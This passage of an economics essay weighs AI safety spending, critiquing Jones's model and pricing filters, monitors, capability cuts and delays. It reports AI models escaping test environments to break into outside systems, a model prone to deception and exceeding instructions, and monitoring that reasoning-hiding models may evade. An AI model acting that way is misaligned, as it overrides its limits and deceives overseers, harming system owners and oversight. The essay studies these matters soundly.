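Jones's spending percentages are too high for the risks he attaches to them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would lower the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even eliminating the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in multiples of one year's income, so it overvalues lives by a factor of ten relative to spending.

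If both are measured in years, the baseline recommendation falls to zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The percentages for different starting risks then apply to risks ten times as large. The best amount to spend is 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, 15.8% for a 10% risk, and nothing for a risk below about 2.4%. The cautious 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year for ten years. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are also too high.

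Counting future people matters more after this correction. A 1% risk justifies spending a few per cent of GDP a year if one future generation is counted, but no spending otherwise.

The higher risks are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those numbers can still accept Jones's main conclusion. But he made a stronger claim to Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that large spending makes sense "even if the probability is 1%". His baseline supports that claim only if safety spending works better than he assumes.

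The survey is also weak support for such a large budget. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper at a meeting in July 2025. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he lists several biases that could distort the answers, including how the questions were framed and how easily people can picture a disaster. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

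Lashkari also suggests planning for the worst plausible probability instead of a single best guess. This leads to more spending if the main unknown is the size of the risk, but to less if the main unknown is whether spending works at all, because the worst case is then that the money is wasted.

### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety spending removes. Jones doesn't claim to have, and his simulations allow for effects ranging from none to very large.

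A smaller budget is more likely to pass the test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides from a talk in May, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. If we value each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, spending that much every year for ten years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by a little over a third of that amount, so the first trillion dollars would have to be two to three times as effective as the baseline assumes.

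This seems quite possible, since people usually take the cheapest and most obvious precautions first. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, whereas the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected cost-effective measures to remove almost half. But their estimates included disasters much smaller than extinction, and those may be easier to prevent.

Lashkari's most important objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development. In Jones's model, safety spending doesn't affect the growth from AI. But most of the measures that researchers propose would also affect how fast AI develops, so their cost includes whatever society loses by getting AI later. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. This is too strong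 if research or better security can remove even a small part of the risk, but it points to a gap in Jones's model, which leaves out what a government would buy with a safety budget of, say, $100 billion.

Extra spending might also buy the wrong things. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, feared that a sudden $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. As evidence, the commenter noted that people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse. The model leaves out this possibility, because its risk function never lets extra spending increase the risk.

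Funders can commit money quickly, but even well-chosen spending needs researchers and organisations to carry it out. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. In the same post, it launched a programme to encourage new safety organisations.

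There is some evidence of unmet demand at a much smaller scale. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that a $1 million funding round run by the website grantmaking.ai attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money. This suggests that another $1 million could have been put to reasonable use, but it is little evidence about whether another $100 billion could be.

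Jones does not seem to have changed his estimates in response to these points. His August 2025 slides, from the month after Lashkari's discussion, give the same results. In his May 2026 slides, he concedes that the simple calculation from the value of life is incomplete because it "ignores the 'effectiveness' of mitigation", but he calls the intuition correct. The intuition does explain why lowering the risk is valuable, but deciding how much to spend also requires some evidence about effectiveness.

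### Covid-19, asteroids and the price of extinction

Jones also supports large spending by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic as people cut economic activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He argues that if the risk from AI is at least that large, giving up a similar share of GDP could be worthwhile.

The comparison makes the sums seem less absurd, but it is a poor guide to the right budget. Jones himself says that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount to lose. The deaths also happened despite the precautions, so the 0.3% doesn't measure how many lives the precautions saved.

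Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and their families. Governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. But a country that lowers the risk of extinction from AI protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing. How much Americans gave up during the pandemic therefore doesn't show how much they would give up to protect the whole world.

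Chevalier, an economist who agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, also questions using $10 million a life. That figure comes from car safety, aircraft safety and similar risks, none of which could end humanity. Jones again has to assume that losing everyone is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths to apply it to extinction. Many people disagree, but governments have not spent as if extinction were worse.

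Chevalier's test case is asteroid defence. By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on it between 2015 and 2024. She assumes a generous total cost of $3 billion and guesses that the work has halved the risk of devastating impacts. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of a collision fatal to the country by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, the spending implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses after allowing for people ageing ten years.

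Her number is rough and probably too low, because she treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. Counting only the asteroids that might bring down civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below $10 million.

People may value avoiding extinction more than low spending suggests. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether spending is adequate when the probabilities are so small. This is even harder for AI, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Spending on asteroid defence is therefore better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend.

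A different objection is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Another reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than $10 million. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was using US agencies' standard for protecting Americans. That describes the paper fairly, but the comparison still matters to a donor who can spend money anywhere.

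### What funders spend now

The best current count of spending on AI safety covers philanthropy. Together, the funders that Manifund listed on 1 November 2026 gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving.

These totals are approximate. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which then grants it again. The 2026 figures include planned as well as completed grants. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI grants. The totals also leave out most government spending and everything AI companies spend on making their own systems safer.

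Other figures differ mainly because they count different things. Air Street Press's *The State of AI 2025* (2025) put the combined 2025 spending of 11 major US safety organisations at $133 million, which is what some recipients spend, not what donors give. Impatient_Longtermist used an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide for 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend at least 3,000 times as much. The $100 million estimate was too low, since Coefficient Giving by itself committed $168 million that year.

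Even the larger total, $1.85 billion, is small compared with Jones's proposals. It comes from donors in several countries but equals about 0.006% of US GDP. Jones's $100 billion is 54 times as much, and 1% of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion, is about 170 times as much. For comparison, Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, or roughly $540 for every philanthropic dollar spent on safety.

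The missing company spending could exceed everything philanthropists give. But even at ten times that amount, the total would be only about $20 billion, a fifth of the budget Jones calls easy to justify.

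## What safety costs a developer

Part of c, the cost in the three-option test, falls on the developer, and the rest falls on other people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure.

Some of the developer's expenses arise once per model and others with every request. If F is the one-off cost, k the extra cost of each request and N the number of requests, then

c = F + kN,

and safety adds F/N + k to the average request. A $100 million research project adds one cent to each of 10 billion requests, but only a tenth of a cent to each of 100 billion. Scale does nothing to reduce k. It is also the only part that raises the *marginal cost*, which is what a developer pays to serve one more request. A firm whose marginal cost rises has a reason to charge more or serve fewer customers. A one-off cost mainly affects whether the model is worth building or releasing at all.

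| Part of the cost | When it arises | Effect on the cost of one more request |
|---|---|---|
| Research, security and safety training | Once per model | None |
| Filters and monitoring | With every request they cover | Raises it |
| Harmless requests refused | During use | None, but customers get less for their money |
| Capability given up | Decided once, felt during use | Usually none, but some buyers will pay less |
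| Later release | Once per model | None |

### Filters and monitors

Anthropic has published detailed costs for the filters that stop people from using its Claude models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the replacement, reports that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the original.

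The replacement adds only about 1% to computing costs, and Anthropic reports that it also resists attacks better. The company first tried a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it, which worked well but increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check that uses much less compute. A small program called a probe reads calculations that Claude has already made while writing its answer, and only suspicious exchanges go on to the more compute-intensive classifiers. In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with about 0.38% before. These refusals probably fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as biologists, so the average understates how often they are refused.

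The percentage also depends on the size of the model being screened, because the same filter would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's running costs. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic found that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added about 25% to running costs.

OpenAI monitors for a different danger, which is that an AI agent will itself steal data, break into systems or try to disable its safeguards. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text that a model processes, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical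 capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored, though it varies a lot between tasks.

When OpenAI gave that figure in August 2026, the monitoring was mostly a research expense. It covered certain kinds of training and testing, plus all work in which OpenAI's new model, Astra, used tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it has since extended monitoring to all customer use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost". The company therefore now pays for monitoring each time a customer gives Astra a task that involves tools.

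*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for this overhead. Each extra task therefore costs OpenAI more to run and earns it less. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. If it monitored a quarter of its computing, the 20% overhead on that share would add 5% to the total.

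Even a small safety overhead can cost a developer a lot of money. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing power to run its models. A 20% overhead on that computing would have cost $800 million, or 40% of the $2 billion left after paying for it. A 1% overhead would have cost $40 million.

The cost is higher still when computing power is scarce, because safety checks then displace paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026. Monitoring alone did not cause that shortage. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each request needs, a developer with a fixed number of chips can serve a sixth fewer requests,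 and the true cost is the revenue those requests would have earned.

### Capability given up

Developers rarely publish what a model could do before they made it safer, but the Chinese company Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. To make the model safer, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A filter like Anthropic's would have been of little use, because users could leave it out.

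*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

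The commercial cost seems to have been modest. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Constantin gives no coding score for the version without the cuts, so the model may have lost some ordinary coding ability. It also became less valuable to customers who test their own software for weaknesses, since they need many of the same skills as attackers. A rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the hacking test, according to Moonshot, so people could get some of the missing ability elsewhere. This reduced the cuts' benefit to society but not their cost to Moonshot.

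The safety gain was limited too, since a model that solves 81% of the tasks is still far more dangerous than Kimi K3. The case therefore doesn't show what a developer would lose by removing a dangerous capability altogether. Reducing the capability further might have damaged the model's coding much more, because writing software and breaking into it require much of the same knowledge.

Sometimes a developer would have to give up efficiency instead. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses a design that needs less computing power for each request but does part of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. If a developer rejected such a design to keep the reasoning readable, each request would need more computing power.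 Fortune does not say how much more.

### Research and delay

Research and security work are harder to price. Tsoy models safety training by assuming that its cost grows in proportion to the data used, while the accident rate falls as a power of the amount of data. If that power is one half, halving the accident rate takes four times as much data, and halving it again takes 16 times the original amount. A developer could therefore remove the most common faults cheaply and still find the rest very expensive to remove.

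OpenAI has not put a dollar figure on its recent security work, but says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In July 2026, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then isolated its research systems more strictly and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some of this was ordinary security that any company would want after a break-in, so only part of its cost counts toward preventing a catastrophe.

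OpenAI also gave up a product that customers wanted. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was also more persistent at finishing tasks (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as an expected major improvement, especially at working without human help.

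The loss was smaller than a cancelled product might suggest, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only a few weeks earlier and OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (covered by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*). The delay cost OpenAI the extra sales that GPT-6.1 would have made in the meantime, plus whatever training work it could not reuse. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI was earning about $1.2 billion a month in late 2025. If GPT-6.1 would have raised sales by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, each month without it would have cost $120 million. The loss could have been much larger if a rival had a better model ready.

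### When safety pays for itself

The cost of safety can also be negative. An agent that lies about its work and ignores its instructions is a bad product, even if it poses no danger to the wider world. Some of what OpenAI spent on fixing those faults would have been worthwhile even if the company cared only about sales.

Early research on the alignment tax found both costs and benefits. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback made them worse at some standard language tests. Mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered much of the loss. People also preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that wasn't. A developer could therefore please its customers with a much smaller model, and save far more than the training cost.

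Tsoy's assumptions lead to a similar result. Accidents add to the cost of every sale for firms that use an AI model, so one-off spending on safety training lowers those firms' marginal cost. Tsoy assumes that this training never makes the AI model less useful, because firms have already chosen the balance between safety and usefulness that suits them and more data only helps them reach it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives self-driving cars as a case where the cost of safety may be small or negative, since few people will buy a car that drives well but crashes. It also describes a case where the cost is positive, because a car that drives itself only on motorways is safer but less useful than one that also drives itself in cities. Better engineering can avoid this trade-off by making the same car both safer and more useful.

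Many measures against catastrophe restrict what a model can do. Anthropic's weapons filter doesn't benefit ordinary customers and occasionally blocks their legitimate requests, and Moonshot's cuts made its model worse at something that some customers would pay for. Making agents more reliable can even increase the danger of catastrophe, because it also makes them more useful to criminals. Customers benefit from monitoring that catches an agent deleting their files, but they benefit much less from the extra precautions needed to catch an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to do enormous damage.

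A profit-seeking developer has reason to adopt any safety measure that pays for itself, even if it does not care about the public. Once it has adopted these, the remaining measures all cost it money. Evidence that past safety work was free or profitable is therefore a poor guide to what further measures will cost.

### Whether the cost rises with capability

More capable systems might need more safety work, or they might be easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues express the possibilities in a model where a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Combining their equations gives

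s ∝ S^α · Y^(−θβ),

where s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster and S and Y are the computing power it spends on safety and performance. The exponents α and β measure how much computing power helps with safety and performance respectively. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

To keep the odds the same, S has to grow in proportion to Y^(θβ/α). Suppose α and β are equal and the developer doubles its spending on performance. If θ is 0.5, it needs 41% more safety spending, so safety takes a smaller share of the budget. If θ is 1, safety spending has to double and its share stays the same. If θ is 2, safety spending has to quadruple. If θ is negative, better systems are safer to begin with, and safety spending can fall.

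Even a constant share may not be enough. More capable systems could do more damage, and society would then want better odds of safety than before.

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ for real systems, and the evidence since then is mixed. The cost of Anthropic's weapons filter fell by more than 95% between versions, but the filter addresses one fixed danger, and more capable models bring new ones. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring because it thought Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, a danger that a weapons filter does not address.

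Alignment has not steadily improved or worsened. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. But the later GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessors.

Monitoring will probably become harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing out their steps and how well they can control what they write. Models with better basic training got better at reasoning silently, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over the written steps. Both changes make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model will do. The two measures are imperfect, but the paper concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.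 A developer might then have to pay for other safeguards, or spend the same amount and accept more risk.

AI could also make safety work cheaper. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, which would let safeguards improve along with the systems they protect. But if developers can't trust these models without having people closely check their work, paying those people would use up much of the saving.

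These figures are all prices for particular measures on today's systems. Applying the three-option test requires the cost of reducing risk by a given amount, such as from 10% to 2%. No one has estimated that cost for AGI, because no one yet knows which measures would achieve such a reduction.

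## What a developer earns from safety

A developer that makes AGI safer pays for the work, but most of the people it protects pay it nothing. In the running example, the developer receives a = 20% of the benefit B and bears b = 1% of the loss D in a catastrophe. These shares are as arbitrary as the other values, but they show how much a company's best choice can differ from society's.

### The private return

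If the developer sells unrestricted AGI, it earns on average

(1 − p0)·a·B − p0·b·D = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 4 = 17.6.

If it sells safe AGI, it earns

(1 − p1)·a·B − p1·b·D − c = 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 4 − c = 19.52 − c.

Safety therefore pays for the developer only if

c ≤ (p0 − p1)(a·B + b·D) = 0.08 × 24 = 1.92.

The social return to safety, (p0 − p1)(B + D), is 40, while the developer's return is 1.92. Of that 1.92, 1.6 comes from protecting the developer's own revenue and only 0.32 from avoiding its share of the damage. Safety that costs between 1.92 and 40 is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

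| | Society, p0 = 10% | Developer, p0 = 10% | Society, p0 = 30% | Developer, p0 = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AGI | 50 | 17.6 | −50 | 12.8 |
| Safe AGI | 90 − c | 19.52 − c | 90 − c | 19.52 − c |
| Highest c worth paying | 40 | 1.92 | 90 | 6.72 |

Suppose safety costs 30. The safety measures make society better off by 10 but the developer worse off by about 28. The developer would lose money on safe AGI, so it would rather sell nothing than sell a system worth 60 to society.

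At p0 = 30%, the developer expects to gain 12.8 from unrestricted AGI while society loses 50. Society should prefer no AGI to unrestricted AGI once the risk is above 20%, but the developer expects to profit from it until the risk reaches 83%. A worse catastrophe also widens the gap. Doubling D to 800 raises society's ceiling from 40 to 72 but raises the private return only from 1.92 to 2.24.

These figures assume that the developer bears all of c, but some of it may fall on other people, such as patients waiting for a cure. If c consisted entirely of lost benefits, the developer would bear only its usual 20% and would accept a c of up to 9.6, which is still less than a quarter of what society should accept. The figures also leave out any prize for arriving first, which would increase the developer's loss from delay.

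### Other ways that safety pays

Safety can also earn the developer money through sales, staff and goodwill. If R is that extra income, the most the developer will pay for safety rises to 1.92 + R. For the developer to pay up to society's ceiling of 40, R would have to be about 38, almost twice what the developer earns from AGI when nothing goes wrong. But if safety costs 5, the developer will pay for it when R is just over 3.

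Buyers who want reliable systems are the most direct source of R. If safe AGI wins enough customers to raise the developer's share of B from 20% to 30%, the private return rises from 1.92 to 11.72. Some of those customers may come from rivals, which adds nothing to developers' combined earnings, but each developer still has a reason to spend on safety. However, buyers reward only the kinds of safety they notice.

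A good reputation helps with recruitment as well as sales. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that a company known for safe development will more easily attract the best researchers, and that a large accident involving its model would damage that reputation. The need to recruit may do more than the need to sell to prevent catastrophes, because researchers understand the danger better than most customers do and can refuse to work for a company they think is reckless.

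Developers do seem to respond to visible failures. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made. It attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier documents about its models, so it knew of them before they caused public embarrassment. It might have made some of the changes anyway, but the timing suggests that publicity helped.

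Developers may also invest in safety because they expect regulation. Some study how to explain AI decisions partly because governments are considering requiring explanations. Companies also have reason to prevent accidents that could lead to burdensome rules. Those rules would apply to the whole industry, so a developer that prevents an accident shares the reward with its rivals, much as it shares the other benefits of safety with the public. Sometimes a company prefers regulation, and Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as an example. Safeguards against its misuse may cost a company more than they earn, and Microsoft called for a law that would require every company to invest in them.

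A developer also has reason to take care because its own employees' lives are at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by eight percentage points is worth $800,000 per person. For a company with 5,000 employees, that is $4 billion, which would pay for a lot of safety work. For 340 million Americans, it is $272 trillion.

The money a company could lose is also small compared with the harm a disaster could cause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If a disaster caused $13 trillion in damage, roughly two-fifths of a year's US GDP, paying out all of that cash would cover about 1% of it.

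Anthropic warns investors in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because an S-1 is meant to inform investors. But investors who use it to price the shares will mostly be pricing a·B and b·D.

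### When buyers reward safety

Askell and colleagues (2019) used the economics of product safety to explain when a company can profit from making its product safer. Buyers have to know how dangerous the product is and prefer a safer one. Any harm has to fall on the buyers, or on someone who can trace it to the company and make the company pay. It also helps if the company knows how safe its own product is and expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

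Buyers of AGI will find it hard to judge how safe it is. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate. Even specialists with unusual access can pass on only part of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its risk report and much other unpublished data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions may have been justified, since helping rivals move faster could itself be dangerous, but customers still have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

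The developer may not know how safe its system is either. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. A company that overestimates how safe its system is will spend too little on safety, even if its customers would pay for more.

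The buyer bears the harm from some failures but not others. A business whose AI agent corrupts its accounts bears the loss. When a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, a biased prediction harms the defendant, who had no say in the purchase. A catastrophe would harm so many people that the buyer's share would be tiny, so even a business that knew the exact risk would have little reason to pay extra to lower it.

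Tracing the harm can also be difficult. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI gradually making people trust online sources less, which nobody could blame on a single company. Even a specific incident can have several causes. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, but if the victims had sued, the two companies could have argued about who should pay.

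A long relationship with customers gives a company a reason to make its products safe, but sudden progress could weaken that incentive. Askell and colleagues argue that if one system put its developer years ahead, the advantage would depend little on what customers thought of the product. The company might gain more from using the system against competitors than from keeping buyers happy.

### A market for safer chatbots

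Tsoy's model, with its travel agencies and their chatbot provider, shows how much safety a market can produce when accidents do hurt paying customers. The provider and the competing firms act in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data, n, to train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own, k, to add.
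4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until buyers take all of it.

Everyone can foresee the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one. A firm's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

u + h/E^β, where E = k + n^ρ.

Here u is the cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, h is the accident cost that training can remove, and E is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the provider's data because that data suits a travel agency's customers less well than the agency's own.

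If L is the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and λ is the price of a unit of data, the firm does best with

E = (β·h·L/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The firm makes up the difference when the provider supplies less safety than this, and adds nothing when the provider supplies more. Extra safety work by the provider therefore replaces some of the firm's work, but it never makes the finished product less safe.

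#### Why the firms spend so much

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but not to the industry.

The effect can be large. If five firms sell products with a similarity of 0.8, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that 73 cents of every extra dollar a firm earns by reducing its accident costs come from its rivals' profits. If β is also one half, each firm aims for about 2.4 times as much effective safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

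Market welfare, which adds consumers' benefit to profits, justifies more safety than profits alone do, because consumers gain from lower prices. In the same example, the firms' target is still about 12% above the level that maximises market welfare. But with only two firms, the target is always below that level, however similar their products are.

In Tsoy's model, total safety can fall as the first few competing agencies arrive and rise once there are many. Each extra agency reduces the sales of the others, which then have less reason to buy safety data. But the provider has more reason to train for safety, because its training helps every agency at once and becomes more valuable with each new customer.

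#### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider pays for its safety data before it negotiates fees with the agencies. A safer model is worth more to each agency, but the agency keeps part of that value by negotiating a lower fee. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone.

If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a subscription, the provider receives half of the value that its safety work creates. If ρ is also one half, it collects only a quarter as much data as would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the agencies would still add data of their own. If the agencies pay for each unit of text instead, the fee raises the cost of every sale and leaves less profit to share. With the five agencies above, the provider then collects only about an eighth as much.

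This shortfall causes more chatbot accidents only if the provider would otherwise have gone beyond the agencies' own targets. As long as the agencies are still adding their own data, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and the industry pays more for the same safety.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. Competition lowers access fees but does not change the amount of safety, provided that switching providers is costly. Another extension counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the best amount of safety can then go up or down. It can go down because safer models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and the extra sales do more harm if training cannot prevent most accidents.

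#### Why the result does not carry over to AGI

The agencies pay for safety because h includes their own losses from accidents. Tsoy leaves the risk of catastrophe out of the model. Lowering that risk would reduce h very little, so the agencies would neither pay the provider to lower it nor make up the difference if the provider neglected it.

The model also assumes that access to AI gives a firm a cost advantage too small to drive its competitors out of the market. This is reasonable for a booking chatbot, but an AGI that can do most of an agency's work could easily give a firm a large enough advantage to drive them out. So the model is good evidence that markets can produce plenty of ordinary reliability, but not that they will prevent disasters.

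### When the buyers are careless too

In Tsoy's model, firms want safer AI because they pay for its accidents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) considers what happens when other people bear much of that cost instead.

They compare the cost of having an AI agent do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the cost of automation falls quickly. Checking takes human time and expertise, which are much harder to expand. This gives four kinds of work:

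| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

According to Catalini and colleagues, AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work moves into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where it is cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

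Suppose a firm earns $100 from a job that an agent can do for $1. A human check costs $30 and removes a 1% chance of an error that would do $10,000 of damage. The check saves society $100 on average, but if the firm would bear only a tenth of the damage, it saves the firm just $10. The firm will therefore skip the check and make $89 on average instead of $69.

Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality. The agents' work meets every target the firm measures but fails to do what people wanted. The firm keeps the savings, while everyone who depends on the work bears the risk of its hidden faults. This problem goes beyond uninformed buyers, because a firm that knows its agents are risky may still use them if most of the harm will fall on someone else.

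Catalini and colleagues also expect good checkers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. They warn that using one AI system to check another, the obvious alternative, may create false confidence because the two may share the same blind spots.

The evidence on that last point is more mixed than their argument suggests. Anthropic's automated weapons filter became cheaper and, by the company's account, harder to defeat. But it screens only for a fixed list of dangerous subjects. Checking whether an agent has quietly misunderstood a month-long project is much harder, and a shared blind spot would matter more there.

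Catalini and colleagues do not measure how much unchecked agents harm outsiders. Much of the damage these agents do will fall on the firm that uses them, which may have to maintain thousands of lines of bad code. That gives the firm a reason to check what they produce, and Catalini and colleagues predict that companies able to guarantee their agents' work will have a strong selling point. The externality is most serious for rare, severe failures that hurt outsiders.

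### What companies supply

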